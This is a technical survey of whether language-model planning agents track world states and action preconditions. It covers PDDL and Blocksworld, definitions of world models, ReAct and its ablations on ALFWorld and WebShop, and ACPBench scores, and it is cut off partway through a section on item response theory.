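# Do language-model planning agents track the state of the world and the preconditions of their actions?

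## What it means to track states, actions and preconditions

A language-model planning agent is a program in which a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text) chooses actions to reach a goal. The actions might be moves in a puzzle, steps of a household robot or calls to software. To choose them well, the agent has to know what is true now and what each action requires and changes. Researchers have argued since at least 2022 over whether language models keep track of these things, partly because the everyday terms for it ("plans", "understands", "has a world model") are vague. Many experiments on language-model agents use more precise terms from automated planning, a branch of AI that goes back to the STRIPS planner of 1971.

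### States, actions and plans

The planning formalism treats the world as a set of facts. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench*, a set of test questions about planning, use the standard version. A state $s$ is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and anything missing from the set counts as false. An action $a$ has preconditions $pre(a)$, the facts that must hold before an agent can carry it out. It also has add effects $add(a)$, the facts it makes true, and delete effects $del(a)$, the facts it makes false. The action is applicable in $s$ when $s$ contains all of its preconditions:

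$$pre(a) \subseteq s$$

Carrying it out produces the next state $t$:

$$t = (s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a)$$

An action changes the state by first removing the facts it deletes, then adding the facts it makes true. Everything else stays the same, which is easy to forget when tracking a state by hand. For this reason, Kokel and colleagues draw questions about change from four pools: facts that stay true, facts that become false, facts that become true, and facts that stay false.

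A goal is also a set of facts, and a state satisfies it if it contains all of them. A sequence of actions is an executable plan if each action is applicable when its turn comes, and a valid plan if the final state also satisfies the goal. Attempting an action that is not applicable is a precondition violation, and a single violation makes the plan invalid. A valid plan can be longer than necessary. In a sample from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), an early and widely used planning test for language models, GPT-4 takes six steps where four would do, and the plan still counts as a success.

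Researchers usually write all this in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues created in 1998 for the first International Planning Competition. A PDDL domain file lists the kinds of facts and the actions, with each action's preconditions and effects. A separate problem file gives the objects, the initial state and the goal, so the same domain file can be used with thousands of problems.

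### A worked example in Blocksworld

Blocksworld, the standard toy domain, consists of some blocks, a table, and a hand that holds one block at a time. A PDDL file from the planning community, headed *4 Op-blocks world*, defines it with four actions. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it.

| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
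| Pick up x | x clear, x on table, hand empty | holding x | x clear, x on table, hand empty |
| Put down x | holding x | x clear, x on table, hand empty | holding x |
| Stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |
| Unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |

Suppose block A sits on B, while B and C are on the table, and the goal is to have B on C. This plan works:

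| Step | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A on B, B on table, C on table, A clear, C clear, hand empty |
| 1. Unstack A from B | holding A, B on table, C on table, B clear, C clear |
| 2. Put down A | A on table, B on table, C on table, A clear, B clear, C clear, hand empty |
| 3. Pick up B | holding B, A on table, C on table, A clear, C clear |
| 4. Stack B on C | B on C, A on table, C on table, A clear, B clear, hand empty |

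Now drop step 2. The plan reads: unstack A from B, pick up B, stack B on C. It looks reasonable, since A was in the way and now it isn't. But "pick up B" has three preconditions, and after step 1 only two of them hold: B is clear and B is on the table, but the hand is full of A. The agent's own previous action deleted the missing fact. Someone who thinks only about where the blocks are, and forgets the hand, will not notice anything wrong. (The opposite kind of failure is a plan that stops after step 2. Every action in it is applicable, so it is executable, but B never reaches C, so it is not valid.)

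Checking a plan is mechanical, so researchers leave it to a program called a validator. The usual one is VAL, which grew out of the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004, *VAL*). For simple plans like the one above, VAL starts from the initial state, checks whether the first action's preconditions hold there, applies the action's delete and add effects, and repeats this for each action in turn. The resulting list of states is the plan's trace, and an executable plan has exactly one. VAL then compares the final state with the goal.

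When an action fails, VAL can also work out what would have to change in the state for the precondition to hold, according to its documentation, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*. In the faulty plan above, "hand empty" would have to be true. This detail is important when the planner is a language model, because its plan can fail for several reasons. Kokel and colleagues distinguish sequences that contain a malformed action, well-formed sequences that are not applicable, and applicable sequences that miss the goal. Only the second kind violates a precondition.

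### How experiments vary the task

Experimenters can hand a language model the PDDL itself or a translation. PlanBench's Blocksworld prompt puts the rules in plain English, for example "I can only pick up or unstack a block if my hand is empty." That raises a worry, since a model that has absorbed enough text about hands and objects might avoid picking up a second block without consulting the rules at all. Obfuscation is the usual countermeasure. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025, revised 2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, replaced every action, predicate and object name with a random string and left the structure of each task unchanged. A classical planner, which works on structure alone, is indifferent to the change, while a language model loses whatever help the names gave it. (PlanBench also has a nastier variant that swaps in misleading real words.)

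Tasks also differ in how much of the state the agent sees and when it plans. Under full observability, the agent sees the whole state, as in the table above. Under partial observability, it sees only some of the facts and has to remember or infer the others, like a robot that can't see into a closed drawer. In offline planning, the agent writes the complete plan before acting, so it must work out every intermediate state. In online acting, it picks one action at a time and observes at least part of the result, as in ReAct, a set-up in which the model alternates written thoughts, actions and observations. An online agent that sees the full state after every action barely needs to track anything, because it can read the facts off the latest observation.

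Finally, models differ in how much they write before they answer. A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, and a reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought. This matters for planning because the model can write out something like the state table above, one row at a time.

### Three claims about a "world model"

VAL can establish that a plan is valid, but not how the model arrived at it. Claims about world models concern that process, though people use the term in different ways. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that they apply it to predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators, and adds that even a policy for choosing actions can be regarded as containing an implicit world model. The claim that a planning agent has a world model can mean at least three things, which need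 different evidence.

Saying that an agent tracks the state of the world can be a claim about its behaviour, meaning that its actions are consistent with that state. For example, after unstacking block A, such an agent does not try to pick up block B while it is still holding A. One tests this claim by observing the agent's actions in as many situations as possible.

Saying that an agent tracks state can mean that it correctly describes the current state or predicts the next one in text. After step 1 of the example, such an agent would write that it is holding A and that B is clear. *From Word to World* (2025) studies language models in this sense, as simulators that predict in text what state will follow an action.

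The claim can also be about activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes its input. It then means that the activations encode the state and that the choice of action depends on them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg turn this into a set of conditions in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). A simple function, typically a linear one, must be able to read the relevant facts off the activations (a trained function of this kind is called a probe). The same facts must not be just as easy to read off the raw input, or the network has done little to compute them. They must not be trivially present in the output either. For what Li and colleagues call a causal world model, the encoded facts must also determine some aspect of the network's output.

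The definition includes the causal condition because a network can carry information that it never uses. Li and colleagues imagine activations that fall into two parts, with the world model in one part and the output computed entirely from the other. A probe would find the state, but the state would not affect the output. Their real example of a representation that meets the condition is a single neuron in an older text-prediction network that tracked the sentiment of product reviews. When researchers fixed its value at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text. The equivalent test in Blocksworld would be to find where the network encodes "hand empty", flip that fact after step 1, and see whether "pick up B" becomes the model's next move. Even this test would not cover knowledge of what actions do, because the definition is limited to representations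 of the current state. Li and colleagues explicitly leave that knowledge to later work.

One of these claims can be true of an agent without the others. An agent can write that its hand is full and then try to pick up B. It can also choose the right action without writing any description of the state, or encode the state internally but act on a simpler cue.

### What "stable" adds

A correct answer about the state at one moment is weak evidence that an agent is tracking it. To track the state, an agent has to maintain an estimate of it over many steps, update that estimate when the world changes, and give the same answer however it is asked.

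Tracking state over many steps is hard because small errors can accumulate. *From Word to World* tests this by running the text simulator for long stretches while an agent interacts with it. The simulator's predictions stayed mostly accurate in tightly structured environments but drifted in open-ended ones. The results also depended on the agent. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini chose the actions, consistency ratios were often below 70%, because its unusual actions led to situations unlike the simulator's training data.

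*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) measures change over time by having a model silently select a target and then hold a conversation about it. After each turn, the experimenters copy the dialogue into a separate context and ask which target the model selected, so that the question does not affect the main conversation. The drift rate is the number of times the answer changes, divided by the number of turns. Any drift is a mistake in this test because the target should not change. A planning agent has a harder task, because most of its facts should persist and a few should change at each step. An agent that still reports "hand empty" after picking up a block is wrong, even though its drift rate for that fact is zero.

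*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the requirement of consistency across ways of asking. Its compression test checks whether a model allows exactly the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. In Blocksworld, for example, all three blocks could be on the table from the start or as a result of steps 1 and 2 above. A model that allows "pick up B" after one history but not the other is not working from the state. The paper's distinction test applies when two histories lead to different states. The model should then find the continuations that are possible after one history and impossible after the other. Those continuations may be several steps long, so checking only the next move can miss the difference.

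### Why success at the task settles none of this

Vafa and colleagues illustrate how little a good score can mean with a variant of Connect-4 played on a grid seven columns wide and 1,000 rows high, where players keep dropping disks until the board is full. Legal moves are so common in this game that a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

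Their experiment with taxi routes is less artificial. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on turn-by-turn directions for rides in Manhattan. The network trained on shortest routes produced a true shortest path 97% of the time for pairs of places it had not seen together in training. A probe could read the current intersection from its activations in 91% of cases, yet it scored only 0.10 out of 1 on the compression test. They then forced detours on it by replacing its chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 6%. A network trained on random walks through the city handled detours far better, so the weakness came at least partly from the training data. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on seating puzzles with three people, solving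 every fully specified puzzle but scoring 0.21 on compression. These results are from 2024, on models that are now old, and don't show how a current model would do. But even for newer models, doing a task well doesn't logically imply representing its state.

In Blocksworld, Corrêa and colleagues observe that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong reasoning model from early 2026, often unstacks all the blocks onto the table and then builds the goal from scratch. This is a sensible strategy, but because a "put down" follows every "unstack", the hand is always empty when it needs to be. A model using this strategy would never produce the faulty plan from the worked example, whether or not it tracks if the hand is empty. Testing whether it does requires a task that breaks the routine, such as one that starts with a block already in the hand.

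There is a serious argument on the other side. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that success does imply a world model if it is broad enough. Their agent has to reach a wide range of goals made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals in sequence, with a failure rate of at most $\delta$ relative to the best possible agent. From the choices of such an agent alone, one can estimate $P$, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

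$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof gives the agent the goal of trying an action many times and getting a certain outcome either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. The agent's first move commits it to one of these options. Varying $k$ and seeing where the agent switches between them gives an estimate of how likely the outcome is. For a fifty-fifty outcome, with $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate is off by at most about 0.11. The original theorem assumes that the agent never randomises and sees the full state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions, but the bound is looser for randomising agents and $\delta$ must be below one half. Removing them makes the result more relevant to language models, which usually pick their words partly at random.

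However, the theorem concerns breadth and depth, which a typical benchmark score doesn't measure. Richens and colleagues also prove that for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, even perfect performance gives no information about the transition probabilities. The theorem concerns only behaviour, so it holds for any mechanism that produces the right choices, including a gigantic lookup table. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, but they see no use in crediting it with a model of the game. They disagree with Richens and colleagues mostly about what "model" should mean, but the distinction matters in practice because a table can't handle a position that isn't in it.

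## What ReAct's mix of reasoning and acting achieves

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) proposed the loop that many online agents still use, in which a language model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the resulting observation and starts again. They argued that thoughts help a model keep track of its progress, and that without them it loses track of the state of the environment. In their experiments, agents with thoughts outperformed agents without them, but it is less clear whether the thoughts helped by tracking the state. Later ablations (experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see what it contributes) suggest that in some models the thoughts did not help at all.

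### A thought is an action with no effects

At step $t$, an agent receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$ from a set $A$. The choice depends on the context $c_t$, which is the record of everything the agent has seen and done so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The agent's policy, $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, gives the probability of each action in that context. ReAct enlarges the set of actions with $L$, the set of all possible texts:

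$$\hat{A} = A \cup L$$

When the agent picks an element $\hat{a}_t$ of $L$, it writes a thought. The environment stays as it was and returns no observation, so the only change is that the thought joins the context:

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

In the planning formalism, a thought is an action with no preconditions, add effects or delete effects. It can help only by making the agent more likely to choose the right action at a later step.

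A thought in ReAct contains no new observations of the environment, because the model writes it from the context and from what it learned in training. A thought can restate a fact from a long history just before the model needs it, break a goal into subgoals, or add common knowledge, such as that lettuce is often in the fridge. It can also add a mistake, which then stays in the context alongside the real observations.

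In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM-540B, a large Google model from 2022, without further training. The prompt contained a few worked examples in which a person had solved a task and typed out their thoughts along the way, and the model continued in the same format on a new task. Thoughts and actions strictly alternated in question answering, but in longer tasks the model decided when to write a thought.

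### One household game played three ways

The experiment most directly relevant to state tracking uses ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. The game runs on a PDDL domain, so its actions have exact preconditions. An agent types commands such as "go to fridge 1" to complete one of six types of task, for example cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. The agent sees only what is at its current location and can't see into closed containers. When a command fails, the game returns "Nothing happens" without giving a reason.

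Yao and colleagues print three runs of a game whose goal is to put a clean knife on a countertop. The ReAct agent solved it with sixteen actions and five thoughts:

| When | Content of the thought | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Find and take a knife, clean it at the sink, put it on a countertop | Subgoals |
| At the start | A knife is likely to be in a cabinet, in a drawer, on a countertop and so on, so check these one by one | Nothing yet; it is a guess about where to look |
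| After seeing knife 1 | Knife 1 found, so take it next | State and next subgoal |
| After taking knife 1 | Knife 1 taken, so go to the sink and clean it next | State and next subgoal |
| After cleaning knife 1 | Knife 1 cleaned, so put it on countertop 1 next | State and next subgoal |

The last three thoughts describe the state correctly, but each only repeats what the game has just reported. For example, the agent writes that it has taken the knife right after the game reported that it picked up the knife. This is much easier than inferring a fact that no recent observation mentions. The agent did need to keep track of where it had searched, because it had planned to check the locations one by one. But it walked past three closed cabinets and three closed drawers without opening any of them, and no thought recorded that these six places were still unsearched. It succeeded because the knife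 happened to be on a countertop.

The second agent, called Act, used the same model and worked examples without thoughts. It found the same knife but tried to clean it at a countertop, violating the precondition that the agent be at the sink. It then tried to take a second knife while still holding the first, and to take the first knife from the countertop, though it was no longer there. It kept repeating these three failing commands and never went to the sink.

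A third agent, which Yao and colleagues modelled on an earlier robotics system called Inner Monologue, could write thoughts only about its goal and current subgoal. It made a subtle mistake in its first thought by planning to find a clean knife instead of planning to find a knife and clean it. It picked up the first knife it saw, put it on a countertop, and then repeatedly tried to put it there again, although it was no longer holding it. Up to the first "put", its plan was executable but not valid, because the knife was still dirty. Yao and colleagues suspect that the thought led the model to treat the knife as clean. If they are right, a written description of the state can harm the agent's performance as well as help it, and nothing in the loop checks that description.

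### Results with PaLM-540B

Yao and colleagues then tested each agent on 134 games that were not among its examples. For each task type, they annotated three examples and built six prompts from different ordered pairs, so that the result would not depend on a single choice of examples. ReAct solved 71% of the games with its best prompt and averaged 57% over all six. Act solved 45% with its best prompt, less than ReAct with its worst (48%). The agent with restricted thoughts solved 53% at best and 48% on average.

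However, the examples in the prompt mattered nearly as much as the thoughts. No single Act prompt scored above 45% overall, but Act's best scores on the six task types average 64%, so different prompts must have been best for different types. ReAct's best scores average 75%. With the best available examples for each task type, the advantage of having thoughts therefore shrinks from 26 points to about 11. In addition, the Act example for the cleaning task in the paper's appendix contains a thought, although its caption says it has none. If the experiment used the example in that form, Act was not entirely free of thoughts on that task type.

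The gap between ReAct's 71% and the restricted agent's 53% comes closest to isolating the effect of thoughts about the state. The restricted agent's examples lack three kinds of thought: noticing when a subgoal is complete, choosing the next subgoal, and recalling where household objects usually are. Noticing that a subgoal is complete is a form of state tracking, but recalling that lamps tend to stand on desks is not. Yao and colleagues removed all three together, so the 18-point gap can't be attributed to any one of them. On the cleaning tasks, the restricted agent did better than ReAct, 68% to 58%.

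The second environment, WebShop, is an imitation shopping site with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must find and buy an item that fits an instruction. ReAct bought a fully matching product for 40% of 500 instructions, compared with 30.1% for Act and 59.6% for human experts. The thoughts here mostly compare products with the instruction, so the result has little to do with tracking a changing state. However, one of the printed runs shows that an action can depart from the thought before it. The instruction asked for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips. The agent approved a pack of 6 in its thought, but then clicked on the pack of 16 and got full marks for the purchase.

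GPT-3 did about as well as PaLM with the same method. The project's code page, *ReAct Prompting* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), reports that GPT-3 scored 78.4% on ALFWorld and 35.8% on WebShop.

### What observations add

The best evidence for the acting half of ReAct comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The ReAct agent could search Wikipedia and look up phrases on a page, while a chain-of-thought baseline reasoned from memory. Their scores were close, with 27.4% exact matches for ReAct and 29.4% for chain of thought. (On FEVER, where the model judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim, ReAct led by 60.9% to 56.3%.) But the two methods failed for different reasons. Yao and colleagues took 50 wrong answers from each and labelled them by hand:

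| Cause of the failure | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Right answer that did not match the label exactly | 29% | 28% |

Fifty failures per method is a small sample, and ReAct's developers did the labelling themselves, but the difference between 0 and 28 cases is too large for either to explain. ReAct does ground a model's reasoning in observations, in the sense that an agent invents less when it can look things up.

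The 47% is just as relevant to planning. This category includes loops in which the model keeps repeating its earlier thoughts and actions, which Yao and colleagues saw often in ReAct but not in chain of thought. They suspected that the loops came from always choosing the most likely next word when generating text. Whatever the cause, a looping agent repeats an action even though the result is already in its context, so an agent can have an observation in its context without keeping an up-to-date estimate of the state.

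### Ablations that edit the worked examples

Researchers at Arizona State University have challenged the idea that the thoughts explain ReAct's success. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) kept ALFWorld and the ReAct loop but edited the two worked examples that precede each task in the prompt. The journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added an Act baseline, more models and WebShop.

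In one edit, they gathered all the thoughts of an example into a single long thought at its start. In another, they replaced every thought with a placebo, an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step. They also reversed the order of the sentences within thoughts, swapped the names of objects and places for synonyms, and replaced one or both examples with examples from another task type. A further version dropped the thoughts and inserted two actions that fail, such as putting down an apple that the agent has not yet picked up. These are the success rates in percent from the journal version, on 134 games for the GPT-3.5 models and 60 games for the other two:

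| Worked examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thoughts (Act) | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Sentences reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Failed actions, no thoughts | 43.3 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
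| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| One example from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

An older version of GPT-4 scored 0% when both examples came from another task type. Verma and colleagues conclude that neither the content of the thoughts nor their position between actions matters much. They argue that the models succeed by imitating examples that closely resemble the task, which they call approximate retrieval rather than reasoning.

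Verma and colleagues also counted how often the action straight after a thought was invalid, which was 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct, 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 90% for Claude 3 Haiku. These rates include badly written commands as well as precondition violations. Haiku failed to produce a single game with correctly written commands, so much of its 90% must be bad syntax. They don't give the rate for actions that did not follow a thought, so we can't tell whether thinking made invalid actions more or less common.

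### How much the edits prove

The evidence that thoughts hurt GPT-4 is strong, since it solved 42 of 60 games without them and 16 with the original ReAct examples. Moving all the thoughts to the start also helped every GPT model, and the improvement for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was tested on 134 games, is well beyond chance. This change keeps the plan but removes the running commentary ("now I have the knife, next I need to clean it"), the part of ReAct that looks most like state tracking. The commentary seems to have been useless or harmful for these models.

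A failed run in Bhambri and colleagues' appendix suggests one way ReAct could do worse than other prompts. The task was to put a pencil on a shelf. The ReAct agent found the pencil, then wrote that shelf 1 was empty, so it needed a different shelf. At shelf 2, it wrote that there was already a mug there, so it needed an empty shelf. The game has neither of these preconditions, and agents with other prompts completed the same task. The model had apparently made up reasons for failing to put the pencil down, and it went somewhere else each time because of them.

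Claude 3 Opus does not fit the conclusion, though. With placebo thoughts, its success fell from 56.6% to 30%, or from 34 games to 18. Even with only 60 games, a drop of this size is unlikely to be chance. Verma and colleagues report the decline but still conclude that the content of the thoughts is not what drives performance. A more natural reading is that some models of that generation made use of the content and others did not. Most of the smaller differences in the GPT-4 and Opus columns support no conclusion at all, since at 60 games a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. (The intervals in the journal version are about ten points either way, which would be right for 100 games.)

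Two of the most dramatic results have more mundane explanations. The researchers inserted synonyms by replacing strings of letters throughout the examples, which also changed longer words containing those strings. "Potato" became "saucepanato" and, more seriously, the command "open" became "oballpointpen", so the examples showed a command that the game does not accept. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 did far worse after this edit but, more surprisingly, GPT-3.5-Instruct and Opus were barely affected.

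The collapse in performance with examples from another task type is also hard to interpret, because agents may understand what an action requires but not know the wording of the command. The prompt doesn't list the commands, so a model can learn them only from the examples. Agents that had to heat something saw two examples of simply moving an object, in which the "heat" command never appears. Five of the six pairings of task and examples leave out a necessary command in this way.

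This objection does not apply to some of the evidence for imitation. When GPT-3.5-Instruct had to put two objects in a place after seeing examples with one object, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%, although the examples contained every command it needed. When it had to move an object after seeing examples of heating an object and then moving it, its success rate fell from 18% to 0%. A model that worked from preconditions and effects should handle both changes easily.

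Changing the wording of the instructions affected scores as much as any of these edits. Every Claude model scored zero with the original prompt. Adding an instruction to output only the action helped Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus but not Haiku, and it cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%. On WebShop, every model scored below 10% under every condition, whereas PaLM had reached 40%. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that scores were lower because their randomly drawn instructions resembled the worked example less. But Yao and colleagues also tested on 500 varied instructions with one example, and GPT-3 scored 35.8%, so a difference in the set-up seems more likely. Scores this low make comparisons between kinds of thought uninformative.

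The most important limitation for state tracking is that all the edits changed the examples, while the agent still wrote its own thoughts during the run. Bhambri and colleagues observe that these thoughts largely copied the style of the examples, so an agent with placebo examples probably wrote few useful ones. But testing whether an agent that has written "I am holding the knife" relies on that sentence when it acts requires changing the thought during the run. Yao and colleagues did this once, by hand, in a failing ALFWorld run. They deleted a hallucinated sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the run then succeeded.

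### Models trained to think between tool calls

Worked examples were a makeshift way to get a model to think, and even in 2022 they suited only the largest models. On HotpotQA, versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters did worse with ReAct prompts than with any of the three other methods that Yao and colleagues compared. After training on 3,000 successful runs, they did best with ReAct. Developers have since taken the training much further. Reasoning models learn to write long thoughts through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. Since 2025, developers have also trained these models to think between tool calls, so a model that runs a search or a piece of code reasons about the result before it makes the next call. This is the ReAct loop without worked examples, so the edits that Verma and colleagues made to such examples can't be applied to it.

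Theoretical work on this training also treats a thought as a kind of action. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) adds thoughts to the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions and studies when an agent will discover thinking by trial and error. In its toy domain, earlier training on several tasks creates the right conditions for this. Since a thought changes nothing in the environment, it can earn a reward only through the actions that follow it. If the reward depends only on the outcome, training favours thoughts that lead to success, whether or not they describe the state correctly. Such thoughts will often be accurate, but the banana chips example shows that they don't have to be.

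The Arizona State ablations don't cover these models. The newest models in the journal version date from 2024, and one of them, GPT-4o, scored zero on ALFWorld under every condition because it put justifications before its commands and the game could not parse them. Newer agents do well with ReAct. *DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used plain ReAct as its baseline, and with it Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, resolved about 66% of the real software issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. But every version of the agent in that experiment writes thoughts, so we can't tell from the score how much the thoughts contribute. In tasks where an agent has to deal with a user over several turns, switching thinking on often lowers current models' success.

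An agent could also score high in this loop while tracking very little state if the observations include the results of its actions, as with the line "You pick up the knife 1" in ALFWorld. A sharper ablation would keep the thoughts but replace every such report with "OK". This would help distinguish an agent that can work out from its own actions that its hand is now full from one that only restates the game's reports.

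## Asking models what an action requires and what it changes

The most direct way to find out whether a model knows what an action requires and changes is to describe a situation and ask. These questions have known answers, and a model can answer them without being good at searching for plans or knowing a simulator's commands. The experimenter includes the current state in the question, so a wrong answer can't come from losing track of earlier events.

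TRAC (He et al., 2023), an early question set, has yes/no questions of four types (projection, execution, planning and goal recognition), almost all about Blocksworld. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa et al., 2024) is broader, covering 13 domains and eight areas, including object tracking, state tracking and the effects of actions. Its questions concern whole sequences of actions, so a model has to update the state repeatedly before it can answer. Accuracy should fall as the sequences grow, because errors compound. A model that makes each update correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, has the right state after ten updates only about 60% of the time. But a wrong answer about a long sequence doesn't show which step went wrong, which is one reason later question sets test smaller units.

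### Eight kinds of question about a ferry

The *ACPBench* questions of Kokel and colleagues cover 13 planning domains. In one of them, a ferry carries one car at a time, and the only actions are to load a car, unload a car and sail. Suppose the ferry is at A with car 2 on board, cars 0, 1 and 3 are also at A, and car 4 is at B. The goal is to have cars 0 and 2 at B and the others at A. This table adapts the benchmark's questions to that situation:

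| Kind | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Which actions are applicable now? | Unload car 2 at A; sail from A to B |
| Progression | What changes if the ferry unloads car 2 at A? | Becomes true: ferry empty, car 2 at A. Becomes false: car 2 on ferry |
| Reachability | Which fact can never become true? | None |
| Action reachability | Which action can never become applicable? | Sail from A to A |
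| Validation | Which action fails first: sail to B, load car 4, sail to A? | Load car 4 |
| Justification | Which steps are unnecessary: sail to B, sail to A, sail to B, unload car 2, and so on? | The first two |
| Landmarks | Which fact must become true at some point in every plan? | Car 0 on ferry |
| Next action | Which action brings the goal closer? | Sail from A to B |

The applicability question resembles the faulty Blocksworld plan, except that the ferry is full instead of the hand. There are 24 actions across all combinations of car and place, but only two are applicable. Three cars are waiting beside the ferry, but it can't load any of them while car 2 is on board.

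The original ACPBench includes every kind of question except the next action, in yes/no and four-option multiple-choice formats. Both formats make the task easier by giving the model candidate answers. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires the model to produce the answer itself. It has ten open-ended questions of each kind for each domain, or 1,040 in all, and scores them all or nothing, so a list of applicable actions that leaves one out gets zero.

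A program grades the answers, and some kinds of question are hard to grade. To check a proposed landmark, for example, the program runs a classical planner to search for a plan that reaches the goal without ever making that fact true. If no such plan exists, the fact is a landmark.

### Scores, and how far to trust them

On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o averaged 78.4% and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview averaged 87.3%, both in 2024. The open-ended versions are much harder. The newest scores come from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, who tested models whose weights are public. Their Qwen3.5-27B column below is for the model with its thinking mode on, and all figures are percentages:

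| Kind of question | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | 25 | 44 | 39 |
| Progression | 78 | 89 | 76 |
| Validation | 62 | 26 | 93 |
| Reachability | 32 | 66 | 57 |
| Landmarks | 29 | 56 | 54 |
| Action reachability | 1 | 12 | 7 |
| Justification | 54 | 46 | – |
| Next action | 55 | 80 | – |

Models are much better at stating what an action changes than at listing which actions are possible. Kokel and colleagues conclude that models lack "even the most basic capability" of identifying the actions available in a state, but several details of the test probably make models score below their actual ability.

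Kokel and colleagues cut answers off after 1,000 tokens (word fragments), or 4,000 for OpenAI's GPT OSS models, although reasoning models often write far more than that. DeepSeek R1 scored 5% on applicability and GPT OSS 120B scored 0%, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, scored 39%. The most likely explanation is that the larger models reached the token limit before they answered.

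The numbering of actions also affects scores. The answer key for validation counts from zero, so the fifth action is number 4. Of o1-preview's wrong answers, 86% were off by exactly one. Miscounting can't explain all of these errors, because they went in both directions, but the model's score of 26% surely understates its ability to find the faulty step. Strict scoring of lists also lowers scores. When Kokel and colleagues gave credit for incomplete lists, o1-preview's score on applicability rose from 44% to 57%.

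The English descriptions don't always spell out the preconditions. The ferry's PDDL file includes the precondition that the ferry can't sail to the place where it already is, but this isn't explicit in the English text. Adding the PDDL to the prompt raised DeepSeek V3's score from 76% to 88% on progression and from 21% to 32% on applicability.

Some of o1-preview's mistakes look like faulty knowledge of actions. It left out the fact that a block becomes clear once the hand has stacked it on another, and it gave transmitting data about the rocks as the way a rover empties its sample store. Some of o1-preview's correct answers are also less impressive than they seem. Of its 16 correct answers about actions that can never become applicable, nine were "None" and four were about stacking a block on itself or unstacking it from itself.

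No one appears to have published ACPBench Hard scores for the frontier models of 2026, so we can't tell from these results how current leading systems would perform.

### Evidence for two abilities

Scores that vary this much between kinds of question might mean only that some kinds are harder. Huang and colleagues suspected that the questions instead draw on different abilities. They put all 1,040 questions to models from three families: Qwen (0.8 to 27 billion parameters), Gemma 4 (up to 12 billion) and Granite 3.3 (2 and 8 billion). They used three conditions:

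- **Direct:** the model answers immediately.
- **Chain of thought:** the model thinks before answering.
- **Scratchpad:** the model works as an agent that can read and write files. It keeps lists of states to explore, states already visited, dead ends and candidate answers.

To analyse the answers, they borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which separates a student's ability from a question's difficulty. Each "student" here is one model in one condition. If there is a single ability $\theta$ and the question has difficulty $b$, the probability of a correct answer is

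$$p = \sigma(\theta - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

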